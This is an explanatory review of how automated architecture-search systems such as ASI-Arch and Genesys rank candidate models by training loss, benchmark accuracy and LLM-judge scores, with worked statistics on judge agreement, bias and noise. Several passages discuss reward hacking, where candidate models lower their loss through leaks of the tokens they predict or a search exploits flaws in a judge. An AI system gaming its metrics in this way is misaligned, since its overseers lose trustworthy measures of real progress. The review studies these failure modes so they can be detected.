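# Ranking AI models by loss, benchmark scores and an LLM's own judgement, and how far such judgements can be trusted

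## What is being ranked, and by what measures

An automated research system uses language models to propose ideas, write code, run experiments and interpret results, which people would otherwise do. Some of these systems do machine learning research, where they search for better models. Each round of the search produces a new candidate, which may be a trained model or a new neural architecture (the plan of a model's layers and operations before any training). A long search produces more than a thousand candidates, too many to train at full size, so the system has to rank them and continue from the best.

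Rankings of AI models are based mostly on measurements of training loss, benchmark accuracy, speed and memory use. Some systems also ask a large language model (LLM) to score each candidate. ASI-Arch, a system for discovering neural architectures that Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, selects candidates by a composite fitness score that gives the LLM's judgement the same weight as loss and benchmark accuracy. Whether this improves the ranking is disputed.

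### Loss, perplexity and accuracy

A language model takes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training loss is the average, over the training text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token given a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 0.69 and a token given 1/100 has a loss of 4.61, so a lower loss means better predictions.

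Perplexity is e raised to the loss. *Mind the Gaps* (2026), a paper on simulating people with language models, explains that a perplexity of k means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among k tokens. It also notes that perplexity has no universal scale. Two values are comparable only if they come from the same text, split into the same tokens. Xu and colleagues trained a small version of DeltaNet, an existing architecture they used as their baseline. Its loss at the first step was 10.88, roughly what an even guess over the 50,257 tokens of its vocabulary would give. After 2,000 steps the loss was 4.57, a perplexity of about 97.

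A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's accuracy is the share it answers correctly, so 300 correct answers out of 500 is an accuracy of 60%. This figure means little unless it is compared with the score expected from random guessing, which is 50% on yes-or-no questions and 25% on questions with four options.

Loss and accuracy can put two models in opposite orders, because accuracy registers only which answer came out on top, while loss also registers how much probability the model placed on it. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, work this out for a model that answers yes-or-no questions and always has the same confidence in its answer. With accuracy a and confidence c,

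loss = −a · ln(c) − (1 − a) · ln(1 − c)

Suppose model A gets 85 of 100 questions right and always puts 99% on its answer, while model B gets 80 right and always puts 80% on its answer. By the formula, A has a loss of 0.70 and B has a loss of 0.50, so A ranks first by accuracy but second by loss. A's perplexity is slightly worse than that of a coin toss, because each of its 15 confident mistakes adds 4.61 to the total loss before averaging.

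Averaging over long texts is another cause. A single wrong token can ruin an answer but barely change a mean over thousands of tokens. Veličković and colleagues prove a strong version of this for a broad class of Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. If such a model correctly and confidently copies bit strings of any length from some sequence, then at long enough lengths there are other strings that it copies wrongly with almost the same perplexity. They tested this on a row of zeros and a row of zeros ending in a one. The results on Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, were noisy but followed the predicted trend.

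Loss and benchmark scores are also measured on different text. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) found that the relation between training loss and benchmark error changes with the training data, while the relation between loss on a benchmark's correct answers and error on that benchmark stays much the same. A model can therefore improve on the training text without getting better at the benchmark questions.

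Loss is a fair guide to large differences between models but a weaker guide to small ones. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small. Models with lower loss on held-out text tended to do better after further training, but in three of the five groups some with lower loss did worse. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) trained a wide model of 128 layers and a narrow one of 512, each with 3 billion parameters. The wide model reached the lower training loss, but the two models' average benchmark scores were within about a tenth of a point of each other. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found, on generated data, that larger models did better than smaller ones at equal loss.

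A single benchmark can also decide which model has the higher average accuracy. In the 1.3-billion-parameter runs of Xu and colleagues, Gated DeltaNet, a variant of DeltaNet, has lower perplexity than DeltaNet on Wikipedia text (16.84 against 17.00) but also lower average accuracy on the eight benchmarks that guided the search (55.09 against 55.76). The accuracy deficit comes from BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, on which Gated DeltaNet scores 6.6 points lower. Without BoolQ, its average is 0.17 points higher than DeltaNet's.

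### What an LLM judge does

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare candidates. The prompt contains the material, the criteria and the required reply format. The reply is either a judge score (a number for one candidate) or a verdict (a choice between two).

The standard version of the method dates from 2023, when several groups were trying it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made the first systematic comparison of an LLM's judgements with human opinion. Its prompt instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, explain itself briefly, and then either rate an answer from 1 to 10 or choose the better of two, with ties allowed. *FairJudge* (2026), a paper on training judges, credits MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena with establishing scalable evaluation by human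 preference and paired comparison.

MT-Bench consists of 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on the answers of six models. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with the human vote in 85% of cases, compared with 81% between two humans and 50% expected by chance. The 85% figure made LLM judges popular, but it excludes ties and verdicts that flipped when the two answers swapped places. Counting all of those as ties lowers agreement to 66%, compared with 63% between humans and 33% by chance. Agreement ranged from about 70% for models close in quality to nearly 100% for models far apart in quality, and a search mostly compares close candidates.

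Scoring a thousand candidates individually takes a thousand judgements, while comparing every pair takes 499,500. But scores may miss small differences, and Zheng and colleagues expected them to shift more than pairwise verdicts do when a different model acts as judge.

### From verdicts to a ranking

The simplest way to turn verdicts into a ranking is the win rate, the share of a candidate's comparisons that it wins. This works well if every candidate is compared with every other. Otherwise, a mediocre candidate with weak opponents can rank above a good one with strong opponents.

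The Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians, corrects for the opposition. It gives each candidate i a positive strength s and assumes that

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

A fitting procedure then finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. If A beats B three times in four, A's strength is three times B's. If B also beats C three times in four, the fitted strengths imply that A will beat C nine times in ten, even if the two have never been compared. The method assumes that quality lies on a single scale. If A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, no set of strengths can match all three results.

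Checking a judge means comparing its output with someone else's, and two statistics recur in this work. Cohen's kappa applies to single verdicts. It corrects the observed agreement p_o for the agreement p_e that two raters would reach if each kept the same proportions of verdicts but gave them at random:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. With the chance levels above, GPT-4's 85% corresponds to a kappa of 0.70 and its 66% to about 0.49. The lower value is the better guide when all the pairs must be ranked, including the awkward ones.

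Kendall's tau compares two whole rankings. It counts the pairs of candidates that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings −1 and unrelated ones about 0.

Zheng and colleagues list ten models with their accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and GPT-4's scores for their answers on MT-Bench. The two rankings agree on 35 of the 45 pairs, a tau of 0.56. Much of this agreement comes from three models that both measures place at the top, in the same order. Among the other seven, the rankings agree on 11 pairs and disagree on 10, and tau falls to 0.05. LLaMA-13B scores 47.0 on MMLU against 37.3 for Vicuna-7B, a small fine-tuned model, but GPT-4 gives it 2.61 against Vicuna-7B's 5.95. A tau computed over a wide field is therefore little guide to how well two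 rankings agree on close candidates. A low tau also does not show which ranking is wrong, since exam accuracy and pleasing answers are different qualities.

### Noise and bias

Errors in any of these measures are either noise or bias. Noise averages out over many verdicts or questions. A model with a true accuracy of 40% will typically score about two percentage points too high or too low on a sample of 500 questions, and quadrupling the sample halves that error. Bias is error in a consistent direction, which more verdicts or questions do not remove. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked several judges to compare the two answers, which should have been about equally good. Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, favoured the answer shown first in 75% of cases and the answer shown second in none.

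In a search, noise in the measure wastes some training runs on candidates that looked better than they were. Bias pushes every round of selection in the same direction, and the survivors of each round become the parents of the next candidates.

### Judging answers and judging designs

Discussions of LLM judges often conflate two tasks. The first is judging answers, in which the LLM reads what a model wrote in reply to a prompt. The text contains everything the LLM has to assess, and people can vote on the same text. Each model also produces many answers (160 on MT-Bench), so much of the noise averages out.

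A judge of designs reads a description of a candidate, its code and perhaps its measured results. If the aim is to find architectures that will do well at full scale, the judge has to predict that performance, because its input doesn't show this directly. The judge in ASI-Arch rates complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty. Efficiency can be measured afterwards, but no training run could show that a rating for elegance was wrong. Reference labels, the trusted outcomes used to check a judge, also take far more resources to obtain here, because each one requires a full-scale training run on a cluster of processors rather than a one-minute human vote. When the prompt includes the loss and benchmark scores, the judge's score partly repeats them, so a composite fitness score that combines all three counts the same evidence twice.

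Most studies of LLM judges' reliability look at how they rate answers rather than model designs. The dedicated judges that *FairJudge* reviews, such as JudgeLM and Prometheus, rate text that models produced. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), which proposes panels of several judges, treats Chatbot Arena votes as the truth when it tests those panels on open-ended prompts. Some findings plausibly carry over to designs, such as a preference for whatever comes first in the prompt, which has little to do with the prompt's subject. An agreement rate of 85% is less likely to carry over, because it depends on the particular questions, answers and voters. Applying either kind of finding to designs is an inference and should be labelled as one.

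### Three views of the judge's place

One view is that the composite fitness should include the judge's score, because it captures merits of a design that loss and benchmarks miss. Another is that only measured results should count, because the judge adds errors of unknown size and direction to numbers that anyone can check. A third is that the judge's score can count once its verdicts have matched reference labels on candidates like those it will rank.

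Much of the disagreement is about facts. People disagree about whether an LLM can tell a good design from a poor one, whether the order, length or wording of a presentation sways it, and whether a different judge would produce the same ranking. They also disagree about whether an LLM shows self-preference, which means favouring its own output by more than the quality warrants, and whether it extends this preference to models from the same family. The rest of the disagreement is about the burden of proof, specifically whether a search may use a judge until someone shows that it does harm, or only after someone shows that it helps.

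## The case for adding an LLM's judgement to the measurements

Most of the case for counting an LLM judge's opinion comes from one system, ASI-Arch. Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025) announced it that July in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, which reported 106 new architectures that they called state of the art. They have since revised the paper, retitled it *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, and lowered the count to 105. The revised table omits SpectralContextMixer, which had a training loss of 5.15 in the small-scale run, well above the baseline's 4.57. The original table marked this difference as an improvement.

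ASI-Arch searches for new forms of linear attention. In a standard Transformer, attention compares every token with every other, so a text twice as long takes four times as much computation. Linear attention replaces these comparisons with a compressed memory that the model updates with each token, so the computation only doubles. The baseline, DeltaNet, is a form of linear attention designed by humans.

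### The search loop

Each round starts with an LLM agent called the Researcher. The system picks one parent at random from the ten highest-scoring architectures so far, plus four examples from positions 11 to 50. The Researcher reads summaries of their results and relevant findings that another LLM extracted from nearly 100 papers on linear attention. It then proposes a change to the parent, writing both a short motivation and the code that implements it. Liu and colleagues give both jobs to the same agent because a separate programmer, seeing only the motivation, might implement a different change.

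Two checks come before training. The system finds the five earlier motivations most similar to the new one, and an LLM decides whether the proposal is new. If it isn't, it goes back for a rewrite. Another LLM inspects the code, mainly for operations that would be too slow on long texts and for faults that would give the model access to the tokens it is supposed to predict.

The Engineer, a second agent, trains the candidate at about 20 million parameters on 1 billion tokens and tests it on 500 questions from each benchmark. If the run crashes, the agent receives the error log and repairs the code, so the system doesn't discard a good idea because of a programming mistake. The system stops runs that are far slower than comparable ones. After the test, an LLM judge scores the candidate, and an Analyst agent writes a report comparing it with its parent and siblings. Everything goes into a database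 that later rounds use.

Many searches run in parallel and share this database. The pool of 50 stays fixed for the first 200 experiments, which encourages variety, and then changes only once every 50 results. The fitness score determines which candidates enter the pool and which can be parents. A candidate ranked eleventh can serve as an example, but no later design will build directly on it.

### The fitness score

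ASI-Arch computes fitness as

fitness = ⅓ · [σ(loss gain) + σ(benchmark gain) + judge score]

Both gains are relative to DeltaNet, and σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−kx))

A candidate that matches DeltaNet gets 0.5 on each measured term. The curve is steepest there and flattens towards both ends. Liu and colleagues chose this shape because linear attention variants usually differ by small amounts, which the steep part magnifies. The flat ends stop one extreme result from deciding the total. They consider only differences within 10% of the baseline. The system discards any candidate whose loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that the model has seen the tokens it was predicting.

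*ASI Arch*, GAIR-NLP's public code repository for the project, reports results in which composite fitness rose quickly and then levelled off, while loss and benchmark scores kept improving steadily.

The paper does not give the slope k, but its published scores imply that k is at least about 12 if gains stop counting at 10%. In one later run, the best candidate's three terms added up to 2.55. The judge's term is at most 1, so the two sigmoids must have added up to at least 1.55. The calculations here assume k = 20. With that slope, the first 1% of improvement raises a sigmoid term from 0.50 to 0.55, while the step from 9% to 10% adds only 0.02.

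The judge scores each architecture from 1 to 10, with DeltaNet fixed at 5 and Gated DeltaNet, its improved variant, fixed at 10. These anchors should help keep scores consistent from the first round to the thousandth. The system then rescales each score s to (s − 1)/9, which puts DeltaNet at 0.44 and Gated DeltaNet at 1.

FusionGatedFIRNet, one of the architectures that survived the search, shows how the terms combine. DeltaNet-style models from this search often send information along several parallel paths and use a router to divide a fixed total weight among them, so giving one path more weight leaves less for the others. FusionGatedFIRNet gives each path its own gate, so local and long-range paths can be fully open together. At 20 million parameters, its loss was 4.4233, compared with 4.5749 for DeltaNet, and its average over seven benchmarks was 39.37, compared with 36.23. Its judge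 score is not public, so the table shows results for assumed scores of 7 and 8.

| Term | Gain over DeltaNet | Value with judge score 7 | Value with judge score 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.3% | 0.660 | 0.660 |
| Benchmarks | 8.7% | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Judge | – | 0.667 | 0.778 |
| Fitness | – | 0.725 | 0.762 |

DeltaNet would have a fitness of 0.481. One extra point from the judge adds 0.037 to a candidate's fitness, whatever the slope. To gain as much through loss alone, FusionGatedFIRNet would have to cut its loss from 4.42 to about 4.30, which is lower than any surviving architecture reached at that size.

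The two baselines are almost tied on loss and benchmark average at this scale, but the anchors put them five points apart in the judge's scoring. Gated DeltaNet has a loss of 4.5678 and a benchmark average of 36.60. With k = 20, its fitness is 0.686, and 0.185 of its 0.205 lead over DeltaNet comes from the judge term. Because Gated DeltaNet is fixed at the maximum, the judge also cannot score any candidate above it, even though every architecture in the revised table had a lower loss in the small-scale run.

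### What is known about the judge

Liu and colleagues have the judge assess a candidate after training, with its measured results, and compare it with the baselines. Their criteria vary. In one passage of the first version, they are innovation, structural complexity, correct implementation and how training converges. In another, they are complexity, computational efficiency and novelty, in addition to measured performance. The revised paper adds elegance. These lists overlap, but judging correctness is a different task from judging elegance.

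The prompt contains a detailed marking guide. The designers also slightly raised the judge's temperature, which controls how random an LLM's output is, to get fuller justifications. They present both choices as ways to make the judge more consistent. The guide probably helps, but a higher temperature makes the judge more likely to give the same architecture a 7 on one reading and an 8 on the next.

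The paper does not name the model that did the judging in the main search. Its appendix prints the prompts for the agents that plan, check, debug and analyse, and for the LLM that extracts findings from the literature, but not the judge's prompt. The judge's exact input is therefore also unknown, including whether it contains the Researcher's motivation for the design. The designers used DeepSeek-V4-Flash for the whole pipeline in two later reruns, presumably including the judge.

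### From 1,773 experiments to five models

The main search produced 1,773 experiments at 20 million parameters. About three in four (1,350) passed a gate that includes the judge's score, so the gate accounted for little of the selection. The designers then retrained about 150 at 340 million parameters, kept 105 of them and finally trained five at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The best of the five beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points of average accuracy, while Mamba2, a human design with similar aims, beat DeltaNet by 0.34.

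Some of these figures changed between versions. In July 2025 Liu and colleagues wrote that a design passed the gate by beating DeltaNet on both loss and benchmarks, without mentioning the judge, and that about 400 were retrained. Their final comparison then used models with 340 million parameters, again trained on 15 billion tokens. All five finalists had higher average scores than the human designs, at 48.18 to 48.51, compared with 47.84 for Mamba2 and 46.54 for DeltaNet.

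BAMG_MemoryGate shows how a less strict selection rule can keep a model that later does well. At 20 million parameters, it had a better loss than DeltaNet but a slightly lower benchmark score (36.17 against 36.23), so a rule requiring improvement on both would have rejected it. At 340 million parameters, it scored 43.42 against DeltaNet's 41.16. However, its lower loss may have been enough to get it selected, and we can't tell whether the LLM judge helped without knowing the score it gave.

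The designers also tested selected variants of three other architectures at 340 million parameters. Each beat its original, by 2.05 points for GLA, 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2. The two reruns produced 120 results each. Their best totals across the three fitness terms were 2.52 and 2.43 out of 3, and their progress curves had nearly the same average height. This is reassuring about the loop as a whole, but the totals include the judge's score, so they can rise without a change in the measured results. In the first rerun, the best total rose by 0.16 between the 20th result and the 120th, and one extra point from the judge adds 0.11 to a total.

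A search that found better architectures is evidence that the full combination of literature, analysis, repair and selection works. Showing that the LLM judge contributed to the gain would require running the same search without the judge, on the same budget, and comparing the architectures at full scale.

### The reasons for counting an opinion

The designers added an LLM's judgement mainly because of reward hacking, where a system raises its score without getting better at what the score was supposed to measure. Liu and colleagues think selecting on loss and benchmark scores alone inevitably leads to reward hacking, and call such reliance "a critical flaw in past approaches".

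A neural architecture can lower its loss in many ways that don't make it a better model. For example, a faulty mask might let a model see a little of the next token, which lowers its training loss without teaching it anything useful. The 10% rule catches a large leak of this kind, but a leak that lowers the loss by 3% would look like a real improvement. A judge that reads the code might notice the smaller leak. The checker that inspects every candidate before training might also notice it, and would do so before the search spends compute on the run.

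Complexity is a better example of something that loss and accuracy don't measure. A search that rewards only these two doesn't penalize useless components, so candidates can accumulate routers, gates and special cases from one generation to the next. A person choosing between two architectures with nearly equal results would normally take the simpler one, because it is easier to understand, debug and scale up. The judge is meant to apply the same preference.

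An LLM doesn't need to judge efficiency, because the system can measure it. A novel design with average results can be worth keeping as a parent, because it may lead to designs that another small change to the current leader would not. However, the loop already rejects near-copies before training, so counting novelty in the fitness score rewards it twice. Elegance is the hardest to defend, because its value in a search depends on whether elegant designs do better at larger scale.

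The second reason is that no single metric should dominate the ranking. BoolQ alone put DeltaNet's average above Gated DeltaNet's at 1.3 billion parameters, and below it in the July 2025 results at 340 million. In a composite score, a fluke on one benchmark can change only part of the total. But a median across benchmarks, or a limit on how much each can contribute, would address this problem more directly than giving a judge a third of the weight.

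The reward-hacking argument is also open to the objection that the search can exploit flaws in the judge's score just as it exploits flaws in a benchmark. Adding the judge protects the search only if designs with misleadingly good measurements usually don't get misleadingly high scores from the judge too.

### Noise in small-scale measurements

A stronger argument for the judge, which the designers do not make, rests on the noise in the small-scale measurements. Each 500-question benchmark has a sampling error of about 2 percentage points, and averaging seven of them reduces the error to about 0.8 points. At 20 million parameters, the averages for Gated DeltaNet and DeltaNet differ by only 0.37 points, or 13 correct answers out of 3,500.

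The models can also barely do the tasks. Random guessing on the seven benchmarks would score about 36.9 on average, and DeltaNet scored 36.23. On BoolQ it got 36.4% right, where guessing would get 50%. Reversing every BoolQ answer would raise that score to 63.6% and the seven-benchmark average by 3.9 points, without any better understanding of the passages. That gain is larger than FusionGatedFIRNet's lead over DeltaNet, which is 3.14 points. The lead could be real, but an average this close to chance is not enough to establish it.

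The table of surviving architectures gives a rough idea of how noisy the benchmark scores are. It lists small-scale results under 100 names, and their benchmark averages have a standard deviation of about 0.98 points. If each candidate had answered its own random sample of questions, sampling error alone would account for about two thirds of that variance. If they all answered the same questions, some of the error is common to all of them, so sampling error accounts for less of the variance. Chance differences between training runs add further noise.

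These scores also barely predicted results at 340 million parameters. The 13 architectures with the highest small-scale benchmark averages later averaged 43.51, and the 13 with the lowest averaged 43.48. HyenaMAFR led at the small scale with 40.69 but reached only 43.38 at the larger one. The best architecture at 340 million, OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter with 44.58, had scored an unremarkable 37.03 at the small scale. Training loss was a somewhat better predictor. The 13 architectures with the lowest small-scale loss later averaged 43.50, and the 13 with the highest averaged 43.17.

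This comparison understates what the small runs can do. It includes only architectures that passed the gate and then did well enough at 340 million parameters to be kept, so the clear failures are missing. Small runs may separate good designs from bad ones quite well and still be unable to rank the good ones. But choosing parents requires ranking the good ones. The table doesn't include the judge's scores, so the same test cannot be run on the judge.

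Adhikari, Timofte and Ignatov (2026), in *Convergence Theory for Iterative LLM-Based Neural Architecture Search*, derive a formula for how far a short training run can be trusted to rank architectures. They compare two variances. One is the variance of the candidates' accuracy after full training, which reflects how much the candidates really differ. The other is the variance of the gap between each candidate's short-run and full accuracy, which they treat as noise. The first divided by the second is the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR. If the noise is independent of quality and both follow a normal distribution, the expected rank correlation is

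ρ = (6/π) · arcsin(r/2), where r = (1 + 1/SNR)^(−1/2)

Rank correlation also measures how closely two orderings match, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for no relation. An SNR of 10 gives a rank correlation of 0.95, an SNR of 1 gives 0.69 and an SNR of 0.1 gives 0.29. If two thirds of the variance in ASI-Arch's small-scale scores were noise, the SNR would be 0.5 and the formula would give 0.56. That figure doesn't account for the possibility that a design's merits change with size.

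Adhikari and colleagues tested the formula on image classifiers that three LLMs had generated, comparing accuracy after one pass through the training data with accuracy after 50. For 16 classifiers from Mistral, the SNR was 0.33 and the rank correlation was 0.93, while the formula would have predicted about 0.48. For 15 from Qwen and 12 from DeepSeek, the SNR was only 0.011, and the formula would have predicted a correlation of about 0.10. The actual correlations were 0.64 for Qwen and 0.50 for DeepSeek, though the DeepSeek result was not statistically significant. The correlation was highest where the SNR was highest, as the formula predicts, but the short runs ranked these classifiers much better than it would have predicted.

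The Mistral result also needs some caution. Its classifiers were spread over three image datasets, while those from the other two models were concentrated on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which most classifiers score close to the maximum. Some of the 0.93 may therefore reflect differences in difficulty between the datasets, which show up even in a very short run. None of these experiments used language models like those ASI-Arch trains, so applying the formula to ASI-Arch is an inference.

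If the measurements are this noisy, adding an LLM's judgement could improve the ranking even if the judgement is noisier than the benchmark. Suppose the benchmark score and the judge's score both estimate the same quality on the same scale, without bias and with independent errors. Their plain average is then more accurate than the benchmark score alone as long as the judge's typical error is less than √3 (about 1.7) times the benchmark's.

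The argument's assumptions may not hold for ASI-Arch. Its judge sees the benchmark results, so the judge's errors are unlikely to be independent of the benchmarks' errors, and it may also be biased. There are also easier ways to reduce noise. Where the benchmarks are large enough, ASI-Arch could halve the sampling error by asking four times as many questions, which a model of 20 million parameters would answer quickly. More questions would not help if a benchmark is too hard for the model. In that case the search needs larger models, easier tests or information from outside the measurements, which the judge could possibly provide.

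### An optional judge in ASI-Evolve

The same group has since built a more general system, *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, March 2026), which applies the loop of proposing, testing and analysing to training data and learning algorithms as well as architectures. They report the same totals for the architecture search, with 1,773 rounds, 105 successful designs and a best gain of 0.97 points.

The LLM judge no longer has a fixed third of the score. Whoever sets up a task supplies an evaluation procedure that returns one main number, which serves as fitness. An LLM judge can be added for qualities that are hard to capture with rules, and the system combines its score with the main one. Making the judge optional suits the wider range of tasks. In circle packing, a geometry problem used to test the system, a program can check exactly how good a solution is, so an LLM's judgement would add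 little.

An LLM still interprets the results in every round. The Analyzer in *ASI-Evolve* reads an experiment's complete logs and metrics and writes a short report, which agents retrieve in later rounds to design new candidates. If the report is wrong, the next agent may try a poor idea, but the experiment will usually expose it. A wrong judge score, however, goes straight into the ranking, and no later step in the formula corrects it.

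## The case for ranking by measured results alone

The case for leaving the LLM judge out of the ranking is that errors in measured results are easier to find or reduce. Anyone who doubts a benchmark score can rerun the test, ask more questions or train the model again at a larger size, whereas having the same LLM judge again may just repeat its mistake.

A ranking without an LLM judge can still reward most of the qualities the judge is meant to assess. Speed and memory use are measurable, parameter count gives a rough idea of complexity, and a program can test whether a model sees the tokens it is supposed to predict. On this view, researchers should measure whatever qualities they want a search to reward. LLMs can propose candidates and weed out broken ones, but they should not rank the rest.

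### Searches that rank on measurements

Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025), in *Language Modeling by Language Models*, describe Genesys, another system that searches for language model architectures. Its fitness function is a plain average of test results:

F(B) = 1/(M · K) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Perf(B, Dᵢ, Sⱼ)

B is the design, the D's are M benchmark tasks, and the S's are K model sizes. Perf is the design's score on one task at one size. A design that scores 40 and 50 on two tasks at a small size, and 46 and 56 at a larger one, has a fitness of 48, the average of the four scores.

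Averaging a design's scores over several model sizes makes the result reflect whether the design keeps its merits as it grows, which ASI-Arch leaves for later. Training every design at every size would take a lot of compute, so Genesys trains many designs at 14 million parameters and fewer at each larger size, up to 350 million. Two designs that stopped at different sizes can be compared fairly only on the sizes both reached. Cheng and colleagues trained 1,062 designs and report that the best beat known architectures such as GPT-2 and Mamba2 on six of nine common benchmarks. These results can't be compared directly with ASI-Arch's, because the two projects used different training text and model sizes.

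Genesys does use LLM opinions, but only before training, so they can't lift a trained design above one with better results. A reviewer agent scores each written proposal, and another agent codes those that pass a threshold. An observer agent then rates the code for quality, novelty and faithfulness to the proposal, and rejects anything below 3 out of 5. A program separately runs the code to check that it trains properly and doesn't look ahead in the text. A reviewer that is too generous lets weak designs through to training, where their results expose them, but one that is too harsh loses good designs.

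*LLM-NAS* (Zhu, Zhang and Huang, 2025) ranks image classifiers by speed as well as accuracy. It looks up each candidate's latency, the time it takes to process an input, in a public table of 15,625 architectures measured on six devices. Training every candidate would take too long, so a statistical model predicts accuracy from 13 quick calculations on the untrained network. The predicted order has a rank correlation of about 0.90 with the true order.

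The accuracy figure in this search is therefore an estimate, just as a judge score is, but its error is known because the table also contains the true accuracies. That advantage is lost for architectures that an LLM has just invented, because no such table exists for them. Even with a correlation of 0.90 across a wide range of candidates, agreement may be much weaker among close ones.

Zhu and colleagues keep every candidate that no other candidate beats on both accuracy and latency, a set known as the Pareto front, rather than combining the two measures into one number. For one small graphics processor, their selection includes a classifier with 94.37% accuracy and a latency of 4.35 milliseconds, and another with 93.88% and 3.36 milliseconds. The user can decide whether half a point of accuracy is worth an extra millisecond. ASI-Arch fixes such trade-offs before the search begins by giving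 the components of its score equal weight.

They also found that an LLM searching without constraints kept proposing a few familiar patterns, so they divided the architectures into six groups, mainly by the number of 3×3 convolutions (a common, compute-heavy operation), and searched each group separately. ASI-Arch's judge is meant to encourage variety by rewarding novelty, but here grouping architectures mainly by a simple count was enough to produce it.

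The ASI-Arch group has itself run searches scored only by measurements. One search in Xu and colleagues' *ASI-Evolve* paper worked on the circle-packing problem from AlphaEvolve, an earlier system for evolving programs. The score is the sum of the radii of 26 circles that fit inside a unit square. Another search looked for a model that predicts whether a drug will bind to a protein, and its fitness score combined four standard measures of prediction quality. On drugs not seen in training, the best design raised AUROC (the chance, in percent, that a model ranks a true drug-protein pair above a false one) from 79.15 to 86.09. A search can therefore make progress without a judge's score, though neither task involved language model architectures.

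### Objectives that LLMs write and programs compute

Someone still has to decide which measurements count and how to combine them. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, give part of this job to an LLM, which writes a short program that converts experimental results into a score. The program, rather than the LLM, then scores every candidate. The LLM may choose a bad formula, but people can read it, and it always gives identical results the same score.

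The candidates are solvers for 3-SAT, the puzzle of finding true-or-false values for N variables that satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The aim is to solve large puzzles quickly. Testing solvers on large puzzles takes a lot of computing time, and a solver that is fast on small ones may slow down badly as the puzzles grow.

The system had collected 42 formulas by the end, which it used to rank 414 solvers. It calculates Kendall's tau between every pair of formulas' rankings and takes each formula's median tau with the others. The formula's weight is

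w = max(median tau, 0) · 0.9^age

where age is the number of rounds since the LLM wrote it. A new formula with a median tau of 0.8 has a weight of 0.8, which falls to 0.47 after five rounds if its tau stays the same. A formula that mostly disagrees with the rest gets no weight. The system rescales the weights to add up to 1 and averages each solver's ranks accordingly. Another LLM agent periodically reviews the formulas and can raise or lower their weights.

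Measurements alone do not fully protect against a misleading ranking. In one case, the expert formula supplied at the start extrapolated from small puzzles to large ones. It ranked one solver second, although nobody had tested that solver beyond 320 variables, and ranked another that had managed 1,810 variables sixth. The first solver ranked high under the formula because its curve on small puzzles was unusually neat, but the combined ranking placed it 172nd.

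Zhang and colleagues then compared whole searches by the largest puzzle size at which the solvers finished more than half of 100 puzzles within a fixed budget. With the expert formula alone, one run reached 2,560 variables and produced the fastest solver of all, while the other stopped at 640. The full combined system reached 1,810 in the original search and 1,280 in a later run, and a run without the agent that adjusts the weights reached 905. The combined ranking seems steadier, but two runs of each are too few to show which approach is better on average.

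Agreement between formulas is also weak evidence when the same author wrote them. If most of them contain the same mistake, the weighting favours the formulas that contain it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this risk is greater when one LLM writes all the formulas, as GPT-5.2 did here. In their method, the LLM's opinion shapes the formulas, which people can inspect, instead of being applied directly to the candidates.

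### ASI-Arch's judge and its published results

ASI-Arch's results allow several checks on the judge's third of the fitness score, even though the individual judge scores are not public.

Efficiency is the easiest of the judge's criteria to check. Xu and colleagues measured the five finalists at 1.3 billion parameters on the same hardware as the human designs. The table gives their figures as differences from DeltaNet. Prefill is the stage in which a model reads its prompt.

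| Model | Training speed | Prefill speed | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | −2% | −3% | +1% |
| Mamba2 | −12% | −45% | −1% |
| ASI-Arch-1 | −20% | −41% | +60% |
| ASI-Arch-2 | −18% | −47% | +42% |
| ASI-Arch-3 | −32% | −48% | +61% |
| ASI-Arch-4 | −20% | −44% | +99% |
| ASI-Arch-5 | −23% | −48% | +45% |

Xu and colleagues read these figures more favourably. They describe the finalists' training speed as within the same practical range as the baselines' and correctly point out that several finalists match Mamba2 at prefill. They consider this competitive given the extra computation that routers and gates require. But every finalist trains more slowly than all three human designs and needs at least 42% more memory than DeltaNet. In the time the first finalist takes to train on 15 billion tokens, DeltaNet could train on nearly 19 billion. The accuracy comparison doesn't account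 for this difference in speed, because it gives every model the same number of tokens.

Some of the gap may come from the software. In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu and colleagues note that the search designs attention mechanisms but not the low-level code that makes them run fast on a particular chip. They also concede that the judge penalizes designs that need a lot of computation but "cannot guarantee" that the results will run as fast as the best human designs. The judge may well have penalized the five finalists. If it did, the penalty was too small to keep them out, and its size is unknown, whereas a penalty calculated from measurements would have a known size.

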